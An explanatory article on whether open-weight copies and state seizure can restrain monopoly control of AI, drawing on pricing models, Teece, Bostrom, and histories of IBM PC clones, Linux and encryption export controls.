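# Open-source copies and government seizure as checks on monopoly control of powerful technology

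## What monopoly control, open copying and seizure mean

A company has monopoly control of a technology when nobody else can supply it and buyers have no close substitute. That control can be broken from outside if other people build a comparable version and let anyone have it (an open copy), or if a government takes possession or operating control of the company's production (seizure). Open copies helped to defeat American export limits on encryption software in the 1990s. Governments have seized railways, coal mines and steel mills, mostly in wartime. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in both remedies because a few firms in two countries produce the most capable systems, as Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

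Suppose only one firm has a technology that hospitals, banks and armies need and cannot make themselves. The price may be very high, but it has a limit, because buyers will go without once it exceeds what the technology is worth to them. The market sets no similar limit on the firm's power to refuse customers, watch what they do, or keep the best version for its own use.

No AI company has monopoly control today. Several compete, and according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in AI, control is spread along a chain of model, computing power, application and deployment, and no organisation holds the whole chain. People in the industry have long disagreed about whether one company could gain enough of it to have a monopoly. The writer of a Google memo that leaked in 2023 argued that AI laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them.

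### How developers make and sell an AI model

At the core of an AI model are its weights, the billions of numerical parameters that encode what it has learned, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which a developer produces them. Staff first collect and clean text, images and code from across the internet. In pre-training, the developer runs this material through a network of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are the weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and needs less computing power but a lot of human labour.

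Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) records that in April 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, put the cost of a training run at about $100 million at that time, about $1 billion for models then in development, and a projected $5–10 billion by 2025–2026.

Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and it uses chips and electricity every time. Most customers buy inference, either by typing into a chat page or by having their software send requests through an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. A model sold only in this way, or through hosts the developer has licensed, is a closed model. The public often uses a model through another company, the deployer, which builds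 a product on it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Unlike with a fully open-source model, the developer may keep the training data and code private. Most users seem content with that. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2025, downloads of open-weight models without disclosed training data overtook those of fully open-source models for the first time. Developers can still earn revenue from models whose weights they give away. Alibaba, for example, lets anyone download its Qwen models and also charges companies for running them on its cloud.

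Someone who downloads a model for free still needs a computer that can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, and running the model at a useful speed requires a data centre with enough fast memory to hold them.

### Knowledge, design, capacity and customers

A monopolist may hold four different things, and rivals get hold of them in different ways.

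Knowledge of how to make the technology leaks through publications and through staff who change jobs. In AI, much of it was public from the start. Engineers at Google, for example, published the transformer, the network design behind most leading models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also argues that the laboratories' advantage in data was largely illusory, because pre-training draws mainly on public internet text that any team could process. The argument applies less well to the later stages of training, where developers tend to keep their data and methods private.

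A working design, such as a blueprint, a chemical formula, a program or a file of weights, embodies the knowledge behind a technology. Some designs are much more useful to a copier than others. Someone with the drawings of a jet engine still has years of factory work to do, whereas a file of weights is nearly the finished product. Developers of closed models therefore guard the file, and most open copies in AI are separate models that rivals train to do comparable work, rather than literal copies of the file. A rival may speed up this training by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself put them ahead.

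Production capacity means factories and materials in older industries, and chips, data centres, power and staff in AI. This capacity is scarce and slow to build. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

Economists count customer ties, along with distribution and support, among a seller's complementary assets. A deployer that has worked with one model for a year has learned how it behaves and where it fails, and has tuned its own product accordingly. Xu and colleagues point out that a customer who switches models loses some of this experience, and so may stay with the incumbent even when a cheaper rival exists.

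### When an open copy is a check

An open copy restrains a monopolist only if all of the following hold.

1. Comparability: someone can make a version that does the same work about as well.
2. Timing: the version arrives soon enough to matter.
3. Capacity: there are enough factories or chips to produce it or run it at scale.
4. Permission: the law lets people distribute and use it.

Whether open copies are comparable depends first on someone being willing to pay to develop them. An essay in favour of open-source AI, published by the London policy institute Chatham House in about 2024, conceded that creating new models was prohibitively expensive, although adapting existing ones cost much less. In *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), Tan, Vincent and colleagues add that well-funded private companies had pre-trained all of the strongest open models of the day. Such companies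 can later decide to withhold their models. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights.

Competition law offers a precedent for considering how soon rivals could enter a market. According to Business Law Today's *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines*, the American merger guidelines of 1992 separated firms that would probably start producing within a year of a price rise from firms that would first have to sink large sums into entry. Timing matters for AI too, because a monopolist that expects a rival within months has less to gain from a high price. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it at only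 several months for advanced models. That limits how long the leader can overcharge, but it may be ample time to sign up customers who will later find it hard to leave.

Open AI models differ from ordinary software in the capacity needed to run them. A copied program runs on the computers people already own. Open weights, Tan and colleagues write, are "inert" without inference, further training and the tools around them, and the burden of running them falls on a small number of hosting companies. The European Union's draft merger guidelines of 2026 describe a firm as "pivotal" if the market cannot meet part of its demand without that firm's capacity, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. If a monopolist in AI were also pivotal in data centres, a free rival model would end its lead in design but not its control of supply.

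Patents, export law, safety law or the terms of the licence can deny people permission to use a copy. Tan and colleagues object that Meta's Llama licence is restrictive and explicitly revocable. The US government has so far allowed open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House excluded them from the framework for frontier AI that it settled in August 2026. If a ban came later, copies would survive on private machines, because nobody can recall weights after release. But banks, hospitals and cloud companies would obey the ban, and copies they cannot use do little to hold down prices.

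### How far a state can go

State intervention comes in degrees. The table runs from the mildest step to the strongest.

| Step | What the government does | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Decides whether, when or to whom the company may supply the technology | Ownership, management and prices |
| Compulsory licence | Lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee | Its own production and any unpatented know-how |
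| Priority orders | Puts government orders ahead of those of other customers, as the US Defense Production Act allows | Ownership and daily management |
| Equity stake | Acquires shares, sometimes with votes or a board seat | Management, with the state as a shareholder |
| Operating control | Runs the production or directs the managers who do | Legal title |
| Ownership | Takes title to the company or its plant | Compensation, where the law requires it |

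A government seizes a technology when it takes operating control or ownership of it. Release approvals, export orders, contracts and equity stakes give the state partial control, which many writers call soft nationalisation. Compulsory licensing is unusual because the government uses its power to create competitors. It would do less in AI than in medicine, because AI developers protect their weights mainly by secrecy, and permission to use a patent does not provide a copy of the weights.

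The steps are ordered by how much legal control passes to the state, but even a mild step can have severe effects. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the US government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The text expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before supplying two models to any foreign person. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is now voluntary in name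 only. Conner is a critic of the administration, and outsiders can only partly test his reading because the government had still not published the framework on 13 October, as he noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

A government can also get most of the effect of ownership without buying or taking anything. If it used enough of the available computing power for its own project, private firms would have too little left to train leading models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this as a de facto ban, with a result similar to nationalisation.

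### Market power and other power

Market power is the ability to charge well above cost and keep one's customers. Regulators can measure signs of it. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), list customers' low sensitivity to price, high profit margins and high barriers to competition. Political and military power is harder to measure. It includes the ability to cut others off, observe them and use the technology against them.

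Satellite navigation shows that monopoly control can matter even when there is no monopoly price. The United States charges civilians nothing for the GPS signal, but it deliberately degraded that signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. To gain independence from GPS, Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put at tens of billions of dollars. Tan and colleagues write that "Access is not governance" to make the same point about cheap chatbots.

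Conversely, a copy may be good enough to hold down prices but too weak to offset power. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026. Given 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, the model never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in about twenty cases. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance, but the developer could. A company in this position might have to match a free rival's price for office work while keeping a wide lead in the ability that matters most to an army or an intelligence service.

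Open copying also gives some of that ability to everyone who downloads the file, including attackers. Spreading power this way does not necessarily restrain whoever has the most of it.

Seizure has the opposite problem, because it can end a company's control but leave the monopoly intact in the hands of the state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favours a US-led public-private project, acknowledges that such a project could reduce the number of frontier efforts from perhaps four to perhaps one. For some advocates, concentration is part of the purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a government may need to centralise AI development to keep its monopoly on violence. A government worried about losing that monopoly would have reason to step in even if prices were low and open copies were plentiful.

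### What different kinds of evidence can show

An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions. Xu and colleagues, for example, assume one incumbent, one deployer and one later entrant, but real markets have more participants. Case histories show how a restriction failed or held, but they are a poor guide to how often each happens, because a technology that stayed secret leaves historians little to study. Studies that measure the effects of forced licences and secrecy orders give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can compare the inventions an order covered with similar ones it did not. Most of these studies concern patents, and their findings may not apply to model weights.

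Figures on AI itself are recent and plentiful, but it is easy to read too much into them. Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen in August 2026. That count shows how much people modify Qwen but doesn't directly measure its market share.

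Statutes and court rulings show what a government may legally do to a company, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do, as the ten days between the executive order and the export directive suggest. Recent official conduct is better evidence of that, though in the American case it comes from a few months under one administration. No AI company has yet been without a close rival, so forecasts are the only direct evidence about that situation, and nobody can yet check them against an outcome.

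## Economic theory: when a free copy lowers a monopolist's price

Suppose every buyer values a monopolist's product at $10, and the product costs $1 to supply. With no alternative on the market, the firm can charge $10 and keep a margin of $9. Then somebody releases an open copy that is a little worse, so buyers value it at $8. It also costs $1 to supply. Anyone may offer it, so competing hosts (companies that run the copy for customers) bid its price down to $1. A buyer who takes the copy gets $8 of value for $1, a gain of $7. To offer at least the same gain on a product worth $10, the monopolist can charge no more than $3, which cuts its margin from $9 to $2.

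That $2 is the quality gap between the two versions. When both cost the same to supply, the monopolist's margin cannot exceed the gap, however valuable the product is. If buyers valued the original at $100 and the copy at $98, the monopolist would still earn only $2. If the hosts had higher costs than the monopolist, the monopolist could add the difference to its price.

If the monopolist charges slightly less than $3, every buyer stays with it and nobody uses the copy. A copy's market share is therefore a poor measure of how much it restrains prices, because a copy with no users could be saving each buyer $7.

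Real buyers differ in what they will pay. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article on an economic model by Alex Smolin and two co-authors, describes what happens when an open AI model enters such a market. Users with little at stake move to the cheap model, and those who value quality most stay with the premium one. The closed firm does best by cutting prices for users in the middle, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two. So the buyers who depend most on the leading product may get little of the discount.

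Switching costs raise the most the monopolist can charge. If moving to the copy costs a buyer $1 in time and retraining, the monopolist can charge $4, and if it costs $7, the copy no longer restrains the price. Customers usually pay this cost only once, so it matters less the longer they expect to use the copy. A one-off cost of $12 comes to $1 a month for a customer who expects to use the copy for a year, but $4 a month for one who expects something better to replace it after three months. Rapid progress can therefore make customers less willing to switch. New customers have nothing to switch from, so a monopolist that can identify them will offer them the lower price.

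### When the hosts run short of capacity

Suppose now that the hosts can serve only a share *k* of buyers, instead of everyone. The monopolist can still charge $3 and sell to the whole market, earning $2 per buyer. Or it can charge $10 and sell only to the buyers the hosts can't serve, earning an average of $9 × (1 − *k*) per buyer in the whole market. The higher price is more profitable whenever *k* is below 7/9, or about 78%.

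| Share of buyers the hosts can serve | Monopolist's profit per buyer in the market at $10 | Profit at $3 | More profitable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.75 | $2.00 | $10 |
| 50% | $4.50 | $2.00 | $10 |
| 78% | about $2.00 | $2.00 | Either |
| 90% | $0.90 | $2.00 | $3 |

The calculation overstates buyers' savings because it assumes that hosts keep charging $1. Hosts with a queue of customers would raise their price towards $8, and then even the buyers who got the copy would save very little.

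A better copy requires more hosting capacity to make the monopolist cut its price. If buyers valued the copy at $9, matching it would leave the monopolist a margin of only $1, and it would prefer to charge $10 to the remaining buyers unless hosts could serve about 89% of the market. The monopolist also has a motive to buy up or reserve capacity that hosts might use. With a copy worth $8, cutting the hosts from full coverage to half would raise its profit from $2 to $4.50 per buyer. Hosts that can charge nearly $8 for something that costs $1 would have a strong incentive to expand, which would eventually end the shortage. In AI, that could take several years, because hosts would need to find chips, power and a site for a data centre.

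### Owning what the copy needs

Capacity is one example of a complementary asset. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece argued that when imitation is easy, the profits from an invention may go to the owners of certain complementary assets rather than to the developer.

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, explains how to tell which will happen. Much depends on how well law or secrecy keeps imitators out. Protection is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use after reading about it. Teece thinks tight protection is the exception. Where protection is loose, the outcome depends on the kind of asset the seller needs. Generic assets, such as the equipment in a running-shoe factory, suit many products and are easy to hire. Specialised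 assets are tied to the innovation. Cospecialised assets and the innovation depend on each other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it.

These assets matter little at first, while firms are still experimenting with different designs and making small quantities. Once the market settles on one design, firms compete on price and scale, and a firm without access to factories, distribution or support is in trouble. Teece's best-known case is EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI introduced the machine in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. IBM, by contrast, entered the personal computer market in 1981 with a machine whose design and components were not considered advanced, and had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984.

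An inventor without the right assets can thus lose to imitators even if it was first. But if the monopolist owns those assets, an excellent copy may barely hurt it. Teece picked his cases for their striking outcomes, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is. AI data centres also fit his categories awkwardly. The same data centre can run any developer's model, which makes it a generic asset, and Teece treats generic assets as almost always available. But data centres are currently scarce, so a firm that holds a lot of them has the kind of leverage he attributed to specialised assets.

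Copying a product also takes money and time. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), collected figures from firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, bringing an imitation to market cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. These costs included research, plant and the start of manufacturing. Competitors had imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years, so patents often failed to keep rivals out for long.

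If those averages held for a product that cost $1 billion to develop, a rival would need about $650 million to match it. They are a reasonable starting point for estimating the costs of a company that trains its own competing AI model, although distillation can reduce those costs. They don't apply to someone who downloads weights another company has already released, because copying a file costs almost nothing.

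### Why anyone pays for a copy and gives it away

Once competition among hosts lowers the price to $1, nobody can recover the $650 million by selling the copy, so a developer needs some other reason to spend it.

Programmers contribute to open-source software partly because they gain personally. Lerner and Tirole (2002), as summarised in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006), argued that contributors win recognition from their peers and show future employers what they can do. Projects credit individual contributors carefully, which makes the signal stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a similar argument to companies in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Talented researchers want to publish, so a laboratory that lets them do so finds it easier to hire. Neither motive looks strong enough to justify the cost of training a leading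 model, which requires a data centre that volunteers can't provide.

A large customer has a stronger motive. Suppose it buys 100 million units a year in the pricing example. A copy that forces the price down from $10 to $3 saves it $700 million a year, so spending $650 million on the copy pays off within the first year, even if the customer goes on buying from the monopolist. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat mention that companies eager to escape Microsoft's power over them as a supplier contributed developers' time and some of their own software to Linux, the open-source operating system. But every other buyer saves money too, so each would rather somebody else paid. The monopolist can also offer a private discount to the one customer able to fund a copy.

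Other firms give a technology away because they sell something that people use with it. Bostrom's example is a software company that releases a program free to increase demand for its consulting and technical support. A cloud company or chip maker can gain from free AI models in the same way, since running them takes computing power. A firm with this motive will keep funding free copies only as long as they bring in enough other business.

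The original developer also has costs to recover. Bostrom describes an objection, dating back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that monopoly profits reward invention and removing them may lead to fewer inventions. At sales of 100 million units a year, a margin of $9 per unit recovers a $1 billion investment in about 13 months, while a $2 margin takes five years. A delay before the copy arrives therefore has some benefit, because it gives the developer time to earn the higher margin. Bostrom points out that copying takes time and effort, so there will usually be a delay even where ideas circulate freely.

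### When a developer opens or closes its own model

A firm may choose to open its own technology, and Xu and colleagues work out when an AI developer would do so. The developer sets a high or low fee and decides how much information to disclose to make its model easier to adapt. A deployer then builds a product on the model, and a rival developer appears in a second period.

Disclosure increases use now, but some of what the deployer learns from it would also help it adopt the rival's model later. The deployer's experience with the first model gives it a reason to stay. In the basic version of the economic model, the deployer stays if the saving from that experience is at least as large as the help the disclosures give it with the rival's model.

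When experience has little value, the developer gains too little from keeping the deployer to justify restricting openness or cutting its fee. It opens up fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When experience is more valuable, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays (Defend). When experience is very valuable, the developer cuts its fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily, which lets the developer be somewhat more open again (Dominate). Openness can therefore fall and then rise as experience becomes more valuable.

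With the figures used in one of the paper's illustrations, the developer's two-period profit is about 24.8 for Harvest, 36.1 for Defend and 25.9 for Dominate. The developer therefore chooses Defend, and openness drops from a maximum of 0.55 to about 0.32.

In this economic model, a law that requires full openness can leave customers worse off. A developer that was charging a low fee to build a lasting relationship can no longer keep the customer, so it raises the fee while it can. Customers may lose more from the higher fee than they later gain from being able to switch easily. This problem can disappear if they can carry most of their experience over to the rival's model.

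Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are about equally capable, so their results are weak evidence about a developer far ahead of everyone else. In their economic model, openness covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as downloadable weights. Meta's move from Llama to the closed Muse Spark looks like a switch to Defend, but differences in capability or marketing could produce the same pattern, a problem Xu and colleagues warn of with market data in general. If their reasoning is right, developers with customers they can profitably keep have good reason to hold something back. The fullest releases would then tend to come from companies with fewer customers to lose rather than from a monopolist.

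### Linux against Windows

A free copy may improve faster than the original, because many people use and repair it. Some advocates of open source expected this to drive proprietary software out of the market. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat built their model of Linux and Microsoft's Windows to see whether it would.

In each period a new group of buyers arrives, and each person chooses either Windows at Microsoft's price or Linux for free. Supplying another copy of either costs nothing. Each system becomes more valuable as its user base grows, because users report faults and other firms write programs for it. Linux improves more with each user than Windows does, but Windows starts ahead. Past users add less to a system's value as time passes. Buyers consider only each system's current value, while Microsoft maximises its long-run profit.

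In the model, nobody will pay more for Windows than the difference between its value and that of Linux. This is the quality-gap rule with a supply cost of zero. If Microsoft considered only current profit, it would charge half of this difference for the top buyer and sell to half of each new group. The other half would take Linux, which improves faster, and Linux would eventually replace Windows. A Microsoft that plans ahead charges less, giving up some current profit to keep more than half of the new users and preserve the lead that allows it to charge for Windows.

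The result is that Windows and Linux coexist indefinitely, with Windows ahead, however fast Linux learns. Microsoft keeps its lead through pricing alone, without relying on switching costs. The exception is when the influence of past users fades so quickly that Microsoft could not keep its lead even by giving Windows away, in which case it has to leave the market.

A free rival can therefore hold down a leader's price for a very long time without replacing the leader. Society's gain is less certain. Linux gives buyers a free alternative and forces Microsoft to charge less, but it also splits outside programmers' efforts between two systems. In some cases, society benefits more when Windows is a monopoly.

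If enough customers commit to Linux whatever Windows costs, and Linux improves quickly enough through use, Microsoft is forced out of the market. Governments could make that commitment in their own purchasing. In a study of 22 countries, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found that Linux server sales were higher relative to Windows in countries where government bodies promoted open-source software. The sample is small, and governments may have been more willing to promote Linux where it was already popular.

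Unlike Linux in this economic model, an open AI model is never quite free to use, because inference costs money. An AI model downloaded and run privately also need not send anything back to its developer, which weakens the learning advantage that Linux enjoys here. But if new AI models quickly make experience with old ones obsolete, past users will soon stop mattering, which is the condition under which the leader can lose its place.

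### Copies that stay a few months behind

The pricing example assumed a fixed quality gap. In a fast-moving technology, the gap depends on how far behind in time the copy is and how fast the leader is improving.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a leader can keep its lead even as others keep copying it. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the cost falls, more developers can afford a capability that only the richest once had, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same improvements also let the richest developers get more capability for the same spending (the performance effect), so by the time others have caught up with last year's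 model, the leaders have a better one. The leader may briefly have a complete monopoly on a new capability when it first appears.

If some measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every *D* months and open copies stay *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). When the lag and the doubling time are both 4 months, the leader's model is twice as capable on that measure. If progress sped up so that ability doubled every month, the same lag would put it 16 times ahead.

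There is reason to doubt the second figure's assumption that the lag stays at 4 months when everything else moves four times as fast. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a poorer developer lags because it must wait for costs to fall far enough. In their figures for image recognition, the computation needed halves every nine months and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so the cost halves about every six and a half months. A developer with an eighth of the leader's budget must wait for three halvings, or about 20 months. If costs halved four times as fast, it would wait about 5 months. The lag would shrink by the same factor as the doubling time, so the gap between the two models would stay the same.

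Several things could keep the lag from shrinking in this way. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than other developers, and each increase adds to the number of halvings a follower must wait for. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. Leading developers have also stopped publishing many of their methods, and some design their own chips, so followers do not get every improvement when leaders do. If AI speeds up research itself, a developer that keeps its best model for its own staff could pull further ahead. Some delays, such as building a power supply, have little to do with research.

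Released weights and distillation help narrow the gap, because followers don't have to repeat the leader's training run. The 16-fold gap is therefore best read as what would happen if the leader's progress sped up and everyone else's delays stayed the same.

Even a 16-fold lead in ability may not be worth much money, because many tasks have a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, for example, and further progress made little difference. Once the free copy also reaches the ceiling, the quality gap closes, and the monopolist's price in the pricing example falls to $1. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader may still keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. In trading, litigation or war, however, people pay to beat an opponent, so even a few weeks' lead can be worth a great deal.

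### Bostrom on openness and the race

Bostrom examines what openness would do if AI became far more capable than people. By openness he means mainly the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If every laboratory has these, he argues, laboratories will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front.

Bostrom thinks this makes it less likely that one developer could keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. It also makes the race more dangerous, because a leader with rivals close behind risks losing its lead if it slows down. Suppose a system needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let another developer, perhaps a less careful one, go ahead. The same applies if the safe version of a system is much slower than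 the unsafe one. So for Bostrom, the long lead that lets a monopolist overcharge also gives it time to be careful, though it might not use the time that way.

One of his arguments supports the opposite conclusion. If developers were confident of sharing in the benefits whoever won, they would have less reason to race. But they would have to believe the promise to share, and releasing one model's weights does not oblige a company to release the next model's.

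Bostrom also doubts that openness always spreads power. If computing power is what limits developers, publishing the algorithms favours whoever has the most chips. He expected this to keep influence roughly in line with existing wealth and political power, partly because he considered computing power fairly widely distributed across the world. Two countries now control most of it, so his view looks less reassuring than it did in 2017. If progress depends instead on one last idea, openness gives a small group a better chance of finding it and taking the lead.

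He tentatively concluded that, for someone whose priority is avoiding a catastrophe, the harm from closer competition probably outweighed the political benefits. People who worry more about one company's power than about an accident could accept his reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

He also argued that publishing science and code makes nationalisation less likely, because it spreads the work across many organisations and countries and leaves less for any one state to seize. But he thought publicity about what a system can do makes nationalisation more likely, because it shows a government when and where to step in. Releasing a powerful model's weights both spreads the work and publicises what the model can do.

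## Case histories: restricted software, encryption and AI models

Software, encryption methods and AI weights are all information, so a working version costs almost nothing to copy. Most people who got around restrictions on them wrote or trained their own versions from public knowledge. Leaked files mattered less, although one helped start the market in open AI models.

### The IBM PC and its clones

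IBM already dominated business computing when it launched its PC in August 1981. Its engineers had less than a year to design the machine, so they bought most of the parts from other firms, including the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. They also published technical details so outsiders could make programs and add-ons. As Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson explain in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, one of the few parts IBM kept to itself was the BIOS. The BIOS was the start-up code, stored on a chip, that programs also used to control the keyboard, screen and disks. A rival could buy nearly everything else but needed a compatible BIOS to run IBM PC software.

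Copyright protects the text of a program but not what the program does. Rivals could therefore write their own BIOS, provided they could show that they had not copied IBM's. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion described Compaq's method, which engineers call clean-room design. Compaq's lawyers had warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. One programmer read the code and wrote a specification of everything it did. A second programmer, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from that specification.

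Columbia Data Products released the first clone of the IBM PC in June 1982, ten months after the original. Its clean-room BIOS spared it a copyright lawsuit, according to the Computer History Museum. Compaq announced a portable clone that November. IBM threatened to sue some other clone makers, which settled. In August 1983 an American appeals court ruled in Apple v. Franklin that copyright covers BIOS code. From 1984 Phoenix Technologies licensed a clean-room BIOS to other manufacturers, so they no longer had to write their own. Clean-room design does not protect against patent claims, because a firm can infringe a patent without copying anything, but IBM reportedly had no special patents on the PC.

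Clone makers could buy the same parts as IBM, so capacity did not hold them back. But IBM ran short in 1983, when its dealers were getting 60% or less of the stock they wanted, and many customers bought clones instead. According to the museum's page on the *Compaq Portable*, sales of that machine were more than $150 million in its first year.

IBM still did very well for several years. Its PC division took in more than $4 billion in 1984, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company on its own. Many business customers would pay extra for a well-known brand. *Market Segmentation and the Sources of Rents from Innovation* (Bresnahan, Stern and Trajtenberg, 1996) estimated demand from the sales, prices and features of PCs sold to American businesses in 1987 and 1988. In its simulation, a new clone took less than 5% of its sales from machines that had a strong brand or the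 newest processor. Nearly all the rest came from other clones or from people who would not otherwise have bought a PC. The market was already full of clones by then, so the study can't show what IBM would have charged without them.

IBM lost its lead partly through its own decisions. In 1985 it ended the PC division's independence, partly to protect its reputation with mainframe customers, and new models then had to go through slow internal reviews. The following year Compaq beat IBM to market with a PC based on Intel's new 386 processor. IBM tried to regain control with the PS/2, a redesigned machine that did not accept existing expansion cards, and it stopped selling its popular PC/AT in the United States. In 1988 a group of clone makers, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, agreed on a rival design that accepted the old cards.

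Buyers got cheaper and better computers, but by the early 1990s Microsoft and Intel held much of the control IBM had lost, and Windows was the industry standard. Microsoft's contract with IBM had left it free to sell the operating system to other manufacturers, so every clone maker became a potential customer. Teece's theory of complementary assets predicts this kind of shift in control.

### GNU and Linux

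The free alternative to Windows began as a copy of Unix, an operating system from AT&T. AT&T at first licensed Unix cheaply to universities because an antitrust decree kept the company out of the computer business, but by the 1980s Unix had become an expensive commercial product. In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced that he would write a free replacement called GNU, and volunteers joined him.

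GNU's developers wrote replacements for Unix's programs one at a time, but they lacked a kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and processor time. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote one for his own 386 PC and posted it online in 1991. Together, GNU's tools and the Linux kernel made a complete system, eight years after Stallman's announcement. The GNU licence, which also covers Linux, lets anyone use, change or sell the software, but whoever distributes a modified version must provide its source code on the same terms. A company that contributes to Linux therefore can't later release a closed version of it.

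Linux spread fastest on servers, the machines that run websites and company databases. Technical staff choose and maintain these machines, and a firm with a thousand servers saves a thousand licence fees. Diffie and Landau recall in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that businesses in the mid-1990s liked the quick repairs and the freedom to customise, and that other firms found they could make good money from maintenance. IBM, which sold servers and services, announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the next year. Since 2017, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run Linux.

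Linux still has only a few per cent of desktop users. Most PCs come with Windows installed, and people buy them to run particular programs, many of which have no Linux version. Linux was therefore not a comparable substitute for most desktop buyers, and Microsoft stayed dominant in that market, much as Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model predicts. Linux did most damage to the sellers of commercial Unix, because their customers could move their programs to it fairly easily.

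Linux also survived a long legal attack. In 2003 SCO, a Unix vendor, sued IBM, alleging that it had put Unix code into Linux. A jury in a related case found in 2010 that SCO did not own the Unix copyrights, but the dispute with IBM went on until 2021. A volunteer project could hardly have paid for that defence, so IBM's sponsorship provided legal protection as well as programmers' time.

### PGP and the export rules

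Free software also weakened a government restriction. For about fifty years the United States used export controls to hold back strong encryption, and Diffie and Landau judge that the policy worked for the first forty. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules, and Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

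Academics published that method in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried and failed to gain legal control over such research. But the government could still control products, because the law classed encryption as a munition. Exporters needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the customer. Americans could use whatever they liked at home, but a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of every product was expensive, so companies tended to sell the one with weak encryption everywhere.

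The strength of the encryption depended mainly on the length of the key. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the government agreed to give quick approval to certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years.

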